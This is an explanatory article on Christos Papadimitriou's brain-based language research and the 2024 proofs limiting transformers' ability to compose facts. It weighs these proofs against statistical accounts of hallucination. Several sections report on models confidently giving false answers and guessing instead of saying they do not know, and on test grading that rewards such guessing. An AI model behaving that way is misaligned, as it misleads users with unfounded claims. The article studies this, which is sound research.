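# Christos Papadimitriou on what large language models can and cannot do

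## His work on language in the brain and his view of AI up to 2023

Christos Papadimitriou is a Greek computer scientist, a professor at Columbia University and principal scientist at the Archimedes research unit in Athens. His original field is complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory any computer needs to solve a given problem. As a graduate student at Princeton, he proved that the travelling salesperson problem remains NP-complete when the cities are points in a plane. This means that no fast method for solving it exists unless P equals NP, which most specialists doubt. His textbook *Computational Complexity* (1994) is one of the most widely used in the field, according to Columbia University's *Christos Papadimitriou*. Three decades after the salesperson result, he, Paul Goldberg and Constantinos Daskalakis proved that it is also hard to compute a Nash equilibrium, a state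 of a game in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. That work helped found algorithmic game theory. He has studied the brain and language since 2013, according to Columbia Engineering's *Christos Papadimitriou*. He also writes novels, including *Turing* (2003), whose protagonist is an AI program.

### Language models in brief

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connection strengths. Its makers train it on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

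Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each mix information between tokens. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token's new value is a weighted average of values computed from the tokens available to it, and the weights depend on how well the tokens match. In "the dog that chased the cats barked", such a layer can carry information from "dog" to "barked" across the words in between. Training relies on backpropagation, which starts from the error in the model's prediction and works backwards through the layers to find how each connection should change.

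A hallucination is a fluent answer that conflicts with the facts, the training data or the prompt. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can read back.

Researchers disagree about how much next-token prediction can achieve. In Lee and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee* (2025), Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, credits it with enabling machines to summarize knowledge, reason about mathematics and create novel work. Whether the models understand the words they produce is still "hotly debated", according to Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025).

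### A brain model made of random connections

Papadimitriou came to language through his interest in the brain. When Hvala (2018), in *Worldly Computation*, asked him what had prompted his move into neuroscience, he called the brain the "ultimate algorithmic, scientific object of study" and said understanding it was the hardest problem in science. He expected the answer to be at least partly computational. He did not judge AI in that interview, four years before ChatGPT, but he was disappointed in the internet. He had once hoped it would bring liberation and equality, and now compared it to a plantation with data as the cash crop.

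His starting point was a remark by Richard Axel, a Nobel-winning neuroscientist at Columbia, that the field has no "logic" for the way neural activity turns into thought and action. *Discovering How The Brain Works Through Computation* (Evarts, 2020) recounts that Papadimitriou wondered what would follow if he read "logic" as a programming language like Python, but one that manipulates populations of neurons instead of numbers. The result was the Assembly Calculus, which Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues (2020) set out in *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons*. Later papers use an extended version called NEMO.

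Papadimitriou gives the rules on three slides of his lecture *how does the brain make language?* The brain has a finite number of areas, each with n excitatory neurons (neurons whose firing makes others more likely to fire). Within an area, any neuron has a synapse onto any other with probability p, independently of the rest. Certain pairs of areas are connected by fibers, which are bundles of equally random synapses. At each time step, every neuron adds up the weights of the synapses that reach it from neurons that fired one step earlier, and the k neurons with the largest sums in each area fire. This cut-off represents local inhibition, which keeps a real brain from firing everywhere at once. If one neuron fires and a neuron it connects to fires at the next step, the weight of the synapse between them is multiplied by 1 + β.

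The slides give typical values of n ≈ 10⁷, k ≈ 10⁴, p ≈ 10⁻² and β ≈ 5%, but these vary from paper to paper. The 2020 simulations used a connection probability p ten times smaller and a β of 10%. With the values on the slides, one neuron in a thousand fires at each step, and an average neuron receives input from about a hundred of the 10,000 that fire in a neighbouring area. By chance, some neurons receive input from noticeably more than a hundred, and those neurons fire next.

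Assemblies form under these rules without being wired in. An assembly is a large, densely connected set of neurons that fire together to represent a concept or word, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949. Suppose a fixed set x of neurons in area A fires repeatedly into area B. At the first step, the k neurons in B with the most synapses from x fire. At the next step, B receives input from both x and those k neurons, so a new set fires that overlaps the first by about half. Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that, with high probability and for large enough β, this sequence converges exponentially fast to a stable set y. From then on, y fires whenever x does, and firing a fraction of y is enough to activate nearly all of it. The sequence never settles if the synaptic weights don't grow.

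The model assumes that all neurons fire in step. Real neurons do not, and Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2023) call the assumption "definitely unrealistic" in *The Architecture of a Biologically Plausible Language Organ*. They keep it because it makes proofs and large simulations possible, and they point to simulations without it in which assemblies keep their basic behaviour.

### The parser

To test whether such a system could do something demanding, Papadimitriou and his co-authors built a parser, which identifies the subject, verb and object of a sentence. An area called LEX holds one assembly for every word. Other areas, such as SUBJ, VERB, OBJ and ADJ, stand for grammatical roles. Each word has an "action", a short set of instructions for inhibitory neurons that open or close particular areas and fibers. Together, the actions amount to the grammar.

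On the input "cats chase dogs", the process runs as follows.

1. The assembly for "cats" fires in LEX. SUBJ is open and OBJ is closed, so the firing creates a new assembly in SUBJ, with strong synapses to and from "cats".
2. "Chase" fires. Its action opens the fibers into VERB from both LEX and SUBJ, and an assembly forms in VERB that is tied to the word and to its subject. Because "chase" takes an object, the action then opens OBJ.
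3. "Dogs" fires. With SUBJ now closed, its new assembly forms in OBJ and links to the one in VERB.

The parse is now a pattern of strong synapses. To read it out, the experimenters fire the assembly in VERB, which reactivates "chase" in LEX, and then follow the strong synapses to SUBJ and OBJ, and from there back to "cats" and "dogs".

Mitropolsky, Collins and Papadimitriou (2021), in *A Biologically Plausible Parser*, tested their parser on 200 sentences, and it parsed all of them correctly. The sentences came from ten patterns they had designed it to handle, with a vocabulary of 100 words. The test therefore shows that millions of simulated neurons can carry out a long computation without drifting into noise, but it does not measure how much English the parser covers. The parser accepts "cats chases dogs", for instance, because it does not check that subject and verb agree in number.

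Papadimitriou's parser takes 20 to 25 spikes a word, or 0.4 to 0.5 seconds of brain time. He compares this with an experiment in which people heard four one-syllable words a second. When the words formed sentences such as "bad cats eat fish", the listeners' brain signals also showed rhythms at two beats a second, the rate of phrases, and at one, the rate of whole sentences. He takes this as a sign that the brain builds a tree for each sentence as it goes, in about a dozen spikes a word, roughly half as many as his parser needs.

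He asks whether the parser is the neural basis of language and answers "not really". Its designers wrote every word's action by hand, and the hard part is explaining how an infant's brain acquires these actions. The parser also has no access to what words mean and cannot produce a sentence. The first version could not handle clauses inside clauses ("cats, when they are fearless, chase dogs"). In *Center-Embedding and Constituency in the Brain* (2022), he and his co-authors extended it so that it could return to a marked earlier word and resume from there. They proved that machines of this kind recognize exactly the context-free languages, the standard mathematical class for nested structure.

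His view of what the work shows about real brains has shifted somewhat. In 2020 he spoke of "our theory" and wondered whether neuroscientists would look for evidence for or against it, and his team had a grant to check its predictions about language with brain scans. At a signal-processing conference three years later, Papadimitriou (2023), in *How does the brain create language?*, answered the question of how he would test the parser on humans with "We will not," and called it a proof of concept. On that reading, the parser is evidence that neurons could parse sentences this way, but it doesn't establish whether they do.

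### Learning words from grounded speech

Papadimitriou's next aim was a system that starts as a blank slate of a couple of dozen areas and learns a language from a modest amount of grounded speech, meaning speech about a scene that speaker and learner are both attending to. He uses "modest" to mean a number of sentences proportional to the number of words.

In this design, each noun has a central assembly in LEX. The one for "dog" connects to an assembly for the sound of the word and to others in areas for vision, hearing, smell, emotion and movement. The strengths of these links change with experience, and together they encode what the word means to one speaker at one moment. Verbs are represented the same way, except that their strongest link is to movement, while a noun's is to vision.

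Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou tried this out in 2023 on two-word sentences such as "dogs jump". The system is not told whether the language puts the subject first, as English does, or the verb first, as Irish does, so it cannot use position to identify the word for the animal. It learns this through repetition, because the word "dog" always arrives together with the visual assembly for a dog, while the accompanying action changes from sentence to sentence. The same neurons in the noun area therefore fire each time and bind into an assembly, whereas the set firing in the verb area keeps changing and no stable assembly forms there. Learning took some 10 to 20 sentences per word, for vocabularies of only a handful of words, and occasional lessons on single words cut the training time by more than 40% in the early stages.

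The 2023 system could not yet put words in order. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou, 2025) added this ability. The system learned vocabulary from about ten sentences per word, and after further training on word order it produced correct sentences for new scenes. It had the most trouble with the two object-first orders and verb–object–subject, which are also the three rarest orders among the world's languages. This is perhaps the project's most interesting result, because nobody had built the pattern into the model and its difficulties might not have matched those rare orders.

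The system is "grounded" only in a limited sense, though, because the simulation contains no images or moving bodies. Its visual area starts out with a ready-made assembly for each object and its motor area with one for each action. In the word-order experiment, the system also receives information about who is doing what to whom. It learns to connect sounds with these prepared patterns. It does not yet handle adjectives, words like "the" or abstract words like "bravery". It also does not predict the next word, the one task on which language models train, and the two authors list this among the challenges ahead.

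### The Paris lecture and the list of what AI lacks

Papadimitriou gave the lecture with the three slides of rules at Sorbonne University in Paris on 10 January 2023 (the date is from the poster, Sorbonne Université's *How does the brain make language?*, 2023). ChatGPT had been released about six weeks earlier. He opened with a list, headed "Fact", of six fronts on which AI was still far behind brains, and he credited the list to ChatGPT. The six were natural language; common sense and understanding of the world; creative problem-solving; flexibility over a lifetime; emotional and social intelligence; and processing information in "wetware rather than hardware".

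A chatbot's account of AI's weaknesses is poor evidence, and the credit may be partly a joke. But he and Mitropolsky gave a similar list as their own in their paper that June, qualified with "arguably". The complaint about language is narrower in the paper and the conference talk, where it covers only grounded language.

The narrower complaint has held up better. By December 2026, the first item on the Paris list is out of date, because language models interpret and write ordinary prose fluently, whether or not they understand it. The item on creative problem-solving is also out of date, most clearly in mathematics, where AI systems have proved results that had been open for decades. The one on common sense is at least partly out of date, since models now answer most everyday questions in text. Flexibility over a lifetime still belongs on the list. In March 2026, the Columbia researcher Richard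 Zemel argued that the most advanced systems are only scratching the surface of learning and improving over time (Young 2026, *What AI Still Doesn't Know*). Emotional intelligence is harder to judge. Wetware describes what a brain is made of, so it could never have gone out of date; the other two lists replace it with energy use, which can be measured. In his Athens lecture of March 2026, Papadimitriou still counted grounding among AI's real unsolved problems.

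After the list he turned to language, arguing that brains have never managed anything harder and that language therefore "must hold the key" to how the brain creates the mind. As it stands the inference is weak, since the hardest thing an organ does need not be the most revealing. He gave a better reason in an earlier talk in Athens, which CORDIS's *Could language be the lens to the brain?* summarizes. He argued that vision and movement evolved along with the animal, but language arose within the last two thousand generations or so, while the brain stayed as it was. Language therefore had to adapt to the brain, and its structure should reflect that. Language models complicate this argument a little. They handle the same sentences after training by backpropagation, which no one has observed in an animal brain, so a method's success with language does not by itself show that the brain uses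 it.

Papadimitriou only asks whether this work could help build better AI. One of his last slides in Paris had the line "A promising way forward in AI?" Two months later, in the talk announced in NYU's *Towards a Less Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked whether systems without backpropagation could make progress where AI lags behind brains, and at the conference he proposed them as a complement to existing AI. He also acknowledged there that other parsers can do much more than his. The best argument for the brain-like approach is that it needs little input, about ten sentences per word. But that figure was obtained with tiny vocabularies and with the meanings supplied in advance, and neither language-learning paper compares the system with a language model on the same task.

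## The 2024 proof about composition and its link to hallucination

In February 2024, Papadimitriou published his first theorems about what language models cannot do, in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024). He did the work as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind in Zurich, with Srini Narayanan of Google and Binghui Peng, a doctoral student he was advising at Columbia. They asked whether the transformer design itself is a root cause of hallucination. Peng suspected that it is, because transformers seemed to him to lack the "capability of composition", according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025).

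Function composition means applying one function to the result of another. The paper's opening example is a wrong answer that other researchers had reported. The prompt included the facts that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771, followed by the question of when Frédéric Chopin's father was born. To answer, a model has to find the father and then look up his birthday. If g stands for "father of" and f for "birthday of", the answer is f(g(x)), where x is Frédéric. Peng and his co-authors point out that ordinary reading needs the same operation. When "it" refers back to "this deficiency", and "this deficiency" refers back to an earlier statement, the reader has to follow both links.

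### Theorem 1

The theorem concerns prompts that contain n sentences describing g ("the mother of John is Helen"), then n sentences describing f ("Helen is a doctor"), and finally a question ("what is the profession of John's mother?"). A single attention layer with H heads processes the prompt. The heads are separate attention calculations that run side by side on the same input, and each outputs d numbers with p bits of precision.

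Peng and colleagues proved that the layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where the logarithm is to base 2. The right-hand side is the number of bits it takes to write down an arbitrary mapping on n items, since there are n values and each takes log n bits. The left-hand side is the number of bits through which the layer can pass on what it has read about f. If R = n log n − H(d + 1)p is the shortfall, then the probability of a wrong answer, over random functions and questions, is at least R/(3n log n).

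Peng described the condition to Quanta Magazine as a limit on the layer's total number of parameters. That description is less precise than the theorem, which does not depend on the size of the weight matrices.

### The proof

The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something together. Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser posed one of the field's classical problems in 1982. The proof has three parties, called Faye, Grace and Xavier.

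1. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and all three know x. Xavier has to find f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can each send him a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Grace may send as many bits as she likes, so the only thing to count is what Faye sends.
2. The most useful thing Grace can send is g(x), which is "Helen" in the example. Xavier now needs Helen's profession. Faye knows it, but she does not know that Helen is the person who matters, so her message has to work for all n people.
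3. There are nⁿ possible functions f. With n = 4 there are 256, and it takes 8 bits to tell them apart. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 different messages for 256 functions, so at least two functions must share a message (the pigeonhole principle). Those two functions differ on some item z. If g(x) happens to be z, Xavier cannot tell which value is right. In general, Faye needs n log n bits.
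4. Suppose now that some attention layer could always answer correctly. The output of each head is a weighted average, that is, a sum of weighted values divided by the sum of the weights. Both sums split according to who supplied the sentences, so the output is (F + G + X)/(F′ + G′ + X′). Faye can work out F and F′ alone, because the weights on her sentences depend only on those sentences and on x.
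5. F consists of d numbers and F′ is one number, so Faye sends (d + 1)p bits per head, or H(d + 1)p in total. Xavier adds the shares, divides and obtains the answer. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log n, this contradicts step 3, so no such layer exists.

The bound on the error rate comes from the same setup. Faye's message carries at most n log n − R bits about n independent values, so on average it is R/n bits short of determining each one. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts that shortfall into a minimum error rate.

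The task is difficult because the layer has to look up both facts at once. It sets its attention weights for "John" before anything has established that John's mother is Helen, so it cannot give more weight to the sentence about Helen and has to compress all n professions into a fixed-size summary. The argument hardly depends on the function g. Peng and colleagues note that it also covers a plain lookup, such as a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token.

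They suggest that the weakness comes from the softmax, the formula that turns matches between tokens into weights, but a later result makes this doubtful. In *Limits of Deep Learning*, Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) used the same three parties to prove a similar bound for one-layer state-space models, which process a text in order and keep a running summary instead of using attention. In that proof, Faye's message has (d² + d)p bits. Both designs rely on a summary of fixed size, and the same argument applies to any design that does.

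### What the bound means in numbers

A hypothetical layer with H = 8, d = 64 and p = 16 has a budget of 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. The theorem applies from n = 855, where n log n first exceeds that budget, but the guaranteed error there is only 0.03%. At n = 2,000, an arbitrary mapping takes 21,932 bits, which is 13,612 more than the budget, so the layer must answer at least 21% of questions wrongly. For very large n, the guaranteed error approaches one third.

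The minimum error rate could be higher than 21%. Peng and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which Faye sends as many complete values as will fit and leaves out the rest. At n = 2,000, she would leave out about 62% of the values. The best possible scheme therefore has an error rate between 21% and 62%.

The theorem applies to a bigger layer only when the prompt is much longer. With 96 heads and d = 128, it starts to apply at n = 14,350, a prompt of nearly 29,000 sentences.

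Peng and colleagues acknowledge such limits. Their bound holds for one layer but not for more, since an earlier layer can find Helen and a later one can then look up her profession. Quanta Magazine reports that modern models have scores of layers, and Peng told the magazine, "It's not easy to extend our proof." The paper's other two theorems deal with chains of thought and with deeper networks. The bound also assumes that f is random. If everyone in the prompt were a doctor, Faye could say so in a few bits, and real facts fall somewhere between that case and complete randomness.

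However, real layers may fail on far fewer items than the theorem requires, because the proof allows the parties to encode their messages as cleverly as they like, whereas an attention head can only take weighted averages. The three authors call complexity results of this kind "mere warnings" that a problem and an architecture do not fit together, and add that in practice the trouble often starts at modest sizes.

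### Six questions from early 2024

To look for signs of such trouble, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard short questions before 21 January 2024. They let the models reason step by step but printed only the final answers, which they describe as typical. The questions are shortened here.

| Question | Correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayes is west of Xaive and south of Ken. Where is Ken in relation to Xaive? | Northwest | East | Northeast | Not enough information |
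| Amy is southwest of Ben. Cindy is northeast of Amy and due north of Ben. Is Amy further from Ben or from Cindy? | Cindy | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Jan was born a year after Nancy, who is seven years older than John. What is the age gap between Jan and John? | 6 years | 8 days | 8 years | 8 years |
| Alice is Bob's younger sister, and Bob is Tim's elder brother. Is Alice younger than Tim? | Not enough information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
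| Aig is Bef's son, and Caf is Aig's son. Does Aig have grandchildren? | Not enough information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aya is Bob's father, and Bob is Cindy's mother. Does Aya have a grandchild? | Yes | Not enough information | Yes | No |

Seventeen of the eighteen answers are wrong, but Papadimitriou and his coauthors call the evidence anecdotal, and six selected questions cannot give a failure rate. Theorem 1 does not explain the failures either, because none of its conditions hold. Each question involves three or four people, and the models had many layers and could write out intermediate steps.

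Later models handle much longer chains of facts. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. One question asked for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew a country's national drink. The model had to identify the country from its flag, a red disc on white. It was right in all 20 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right in one. A longer question led from the Danube to a capital city, its airport, the inventor the airport is named after, and finally a chemical element. Astra got that right in 70% of 50 runs. Subramani wrote only 24 prompts and did not choose them systematically. The prompts also tested facts that the model remembered from training, whereas the 2024 questions supplied the facts in the prompt. Still,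 a current model can evidently compose several facts without writing anything down, though not reliably.

### Does failing to compose explain hallucination?

There is good evidence that models with many layers can know two facts and fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they sometimes succeeded when one of the two facts was real. These experiments give some support to Peng's suspicion, but they do not show that such failures have the cause identified in Theorem 1. The Chopin question doesn't fit the theorem, since its prompt needs only a couple of facts.

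A more basic gap is that Theorem 1 does not explain why a model would state a confident falsehood, which is what people mean by a "hallucination". The theorem shows only that a layer will sometimes be unable to produce the right answer, and "I don't know" counts as an error just as a false date does.

Many hallucinations also involve no composition. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. The question required recalling a single fact, which the model did not have. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

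### The statistical explanation

The main rival explanation comes from Kalai, who is now at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala, who co-authored the Assembly Calculus with Papadimitriou. Their paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a minimum rate of hallucination that has "nothing to do with the transformer LM architecture". This minimum applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

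Their argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample occur exactly once, many others are probably missing from it, and the share that occurs once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. A model that predicts text well has to be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur in real text. It therefore has to assign some probability to facts absent from its training data. But it cannot distinguish these facts from the far more numerous false statements that are also absent, so most of the new statements it generates are false. The hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that occur once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays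 wrong. In Georgia Tech's *From Socrates to ChatGPT* (2025), Kalai contrasts country capitals, which occur many times and which models seldom get wrong, with the birthdays of people's pets.

This first version left out prompts and defined truth narrowly. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct conclusion drawn from two articles. This makes the framework a poor tool for studying composition.

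The 2025 paper fixes both defects by adding prompts and sorting answers into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues use the language model as a classifier that accepts any statement whose probability is above a set threshold, and test it on an even mixture of true statements and random errors. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. The bound holds for calibrated models when plausible errors far outnumber valid answers, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. So anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart also makes a model write false ones.

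All this applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Further training could teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. On a test that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

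Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how becoming more careful affects a model's accuracy score. They had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer when the two attempts disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The more trustworthy version therefore ranks lower on accuracy alone. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how many of today's hallucinations it has caused. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

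### Which false answers each account covers

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an unintended result of training and testing "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". This conflicts less than it seems to with what Papadimitriou and his co-authors set out to show, because Kalai and Vempala exclude two kinds of mistake from their bound. The first kind concerns things that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. The second contradicts a text the model was given, and they see no clear statistical reason for it. The Chopin error is of the second kind, because the prompt contained everything the model needed.

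The later papers also allow for faults in the architecture. Kalai and colleagues' category of "poor models" includes errors that arise because a type of model cannot represent a task well, such as counting the letters in a word, which is hard for a model that reads tokens. A layer that cannot compose functions belongs in the same category. Peng and colleagues cite Kalai and Vempala, and accept that models also make mistakes when no next token is clearly the most likely.

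The statistical account therefore applies to invented birthdays, and the composition account to wrong answers to questions that link facts in a long prompt. Theorem 1 covers only single-layer transformers, but Quanta Magazine reports that in December 2024 Peng and colleagues at Berkeley proved that transformers with many layers also cannot solve certain complicated compositional tasks. Neither account explains invented book and article titles very well. Titles tend to occur many times in the training data, so the statistical bound does not imply such errors, and recalling a title involves no composition. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all.

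The correct answer to both appendix questions, about Alice and Aig, was that there wasn't enough information, but all three models answered "Yes". This looks more like the habit of guessing that Kalai and his colleagues describe than a failure to compose. The difference matters for the remedy, because a model that recognized when it had failed to link two facts, and said so, would no longer be hallucinating, even though it would still be subject to any limit on composition.

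## Whether depth, scale and step-by-step reasoning remove the limits, 2024 to 2026

More layers, greater width or written intermediate steps might each remove the limit that Theorem 1 sets for a single attention layer. Peng and colleagues addressed layers and written steps in the same 2024 paper, partly to explain experiments from 2023.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues ran those experiments for *Faith and Fate* (2023). They tested language models on compositional tasks, loosely, tasks that chain many elementary steps. In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. The team also used versions of the "zebra puzzle". The original, published in *Life International* in 1962, describes five houses in 15 sentences,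 giving details such as colour, pet and the owner's nationality, and asks who owns the zebra. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

Dziri's team then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems. The model did very well on new problems of the same kinds, but it got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one. Dziri concluded that it had not learned the method of multiplication.

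Her paper also derives how errors accumulate when a model repeats an imperfect step. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without an error in only 37% of cases. Accuracy would then fall steeply as problems got larger, even if nothing in the architecture prevented a correct answer.

### More layers

Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper applies to any fixed number of layers. Its proof relies on the fact that a computer needs very little working memory to reproduce what a transformer does. Suppose the prompt has N tokens. To compute one token's new value in the first layer, a program can loop over all N tokens, work out each weight and add up the weighted values. It only has to store its place in the loop and the running totals, which takes a number of bits proportional to log N. That is too little memory to hold all the first layer's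 outputs, so the program recomputes each one when the second layer needs it, then discards it. Each further layer adds more nested loops, which take a great deal of time but little memory.

L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that L is smaller than NL, the class that a machine with the same memory could solve if it could also guess correctly. If they are right, no fixed stack of layers can solve the hardest problems in NL on inputs of every size. Two of these problems are reachability (whether some chain of permitted steps leads from one state to another) and 2-SAT (whether a set of conditions of the form "A or B" can all hold together). Unless L equals the larger class P, a fixed stack of layers also cannot solve Horn-SAT, which involves rules such as "if A and B, then C", or circuit evaluation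 (computing the output of a network of simple operations).

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the memory bound was already known. Earlier work had placed transformers without written steps in TC⁰, a class of problems within L that fixed-depth circuits can solve. But Kolaitis and Sengupta point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that nobody has proved even that TC⁰ differs from P, so Theorem 3 remains conditional.

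Peng and colleagues believe that the theorem "goes a long way towards explaining" the failures Dziri's team found. This is doubtful for multiplication, which is an easy special case of circuit evaluation. A program can multiply two numbers in logarithmic memory by working through the columns from right to left, adding up the products of digits in each and remembering only the running sum and the carry. The theorem therefore does not rule out multiplication, however long the numbers are. It fits logic puzzles better, but it concerns puzzles that grow without limit, and GPT-4 was already failing on puzzles with four houses.

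In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (December 2024), Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any conjecture, that for any fixed L, a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if the prompt is long enough compared with the model's width. Papadimitriou was not a co-author.

This result depends on the order of the prompt, which starts with the function that the model must apply last and ends with the question. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the tokens that describe that function contain no information about which of its values will matter. The question also supplies an extra input for each function after the first, which stops the model from working out the combined result in advance.

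The proof extends the story of Faye, Grace and Xavier to a line of players, one for each function, who exchange one round of messages per layer. After each round, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible later functions that still look identical to the players holding the earlier ones. After L rounds, the player who has to answer cannot tell apart two versions of the last function that lead to different answers.

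A small model can solve the task with one extra layer, or with a single layer if it writes L intermediate steps. The bound also applies only to extremely long prompts. For two layers, it requires a prompt of at least (Hdp)²⁵⁶ tokens, with H, d and p as in Theorem 1. For layers the size of the small one in the earlier example, Hdp is 8,192, so the prompt would need more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tokens. The result is important in theory because it proves that depth matters without relying on any conjecture, but it does not apply to any prompt a person could write. The true threshold may be far lower, but the proof does not determine it.

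### Wider layers and more data

A wider layer raises the list length at which Theorem 1 starts to apply, but a model's size is fixed once it is built, and the lists can always get longer. Peng told Quanta Magazine, "If your model gets larger, you can solve much harder problems," but added that scaling up the problems makes them hard again.

In practice, the prompt has a maximum length too. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. At six tokens a sentence, that leaves room for two lists of about 21,000 items each. An arbitrary mapping on 21,000 items takes about 300,000 bits, and the larger layer in the earlier example, with 96 heads, can pass on about 198,000. Theorem 1 would therefore apply to a layer a little over one and a half times as wide only for prompts longer than the maximum.

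More training data is a less certain remedy, as the 1.8 million multiplication examples showed. Changing how the model represents numbers can help more. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues gave each digit extra information about its position and trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 20 digits. According to Quanta Magazine, it then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without the extra information.

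### Written steps

A chain of thought helps because it splits a composition into separate lookups. Once the model has written "Helen", it can match that word with the sentence about Helen's profession. Peng and colleagues accept that this can solve a single composition. In their Theorem 2, they prove that when a model has to apply a function many times, as in f(f(f(x))), one layer needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps, where n is the number of items in the list.

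The proof uses pointer chasing, the problem Papadimitriou and Sipser posed in 1982. Alice knows one function and Bob another, and they have to apply the two in turn, each time to the previous result. They could do this by jointly simulating an attention layer, exchanging two rounds of messages for each step it writes. If the layer needed very few steps, they could solve the problem with fewer rounds and bits than pointer chasing is known to require, which is a contradiction.

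This lower bound is very weak. The proof has a constant of 1/100, so when Hdp is 8,192, the bound requires ten steps only if √(n/8,192) reaches 1,000, which means a list of about eight billion items. The task in that case consists of about ten applications of the function. The obvious method, described in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), is to look up one pointer, write it down and look up the next, which would also take ten steps. Theorem 2 therefore shows that a layer cannot skip many steps when the list is enormous, but it gives no reason to think that writing the steps out would fail. For an idealized layer in which each head attends to only one token, a later paper, *Indexing* (2026), reports that k applications take exactly k steps, however large the layer.

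Written steps also remove the obstacle in Theorem 3. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, published four months before the 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that writes t tokens can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine t steps. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In their construction, the written tokens record what the machine has done. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the head's past movements to get its position, finds the last time the head was there and retrieves the symbol written then.

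The gain depends on the number of steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can still solve only problems in L. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which include reachability, 2-SAT, Horn-SAT and circuit evaluation. Theorem 3 thus applies to models that write little or nothing before they answer.

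Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealized transformer, but not that training will find them. Haotian Ye, who obtained a related result as an undergraduate at Peking University, gave Quanta Magazine the same warning about his own proof. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) addresses this gap by proving that rewarding only the final outcome can teach transformers to reason, given the right data. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical.

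No fixed allowance of steps is enough for every problem. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that transformers can solve strictly more problems with about n^1.01 steps than with n, and that the same holds for larger allowances. They first combined known simulations between transformers and Turing machines to show that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t. They then narrowed the gap by padding the input with meaningless symbols. If a small increase in steps added nothing, then by the padding argument the next small increase would add nothing either, and so on up to t⁹, which would contradict the first result. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that ordinary computers can also solve more problems when they have more time.

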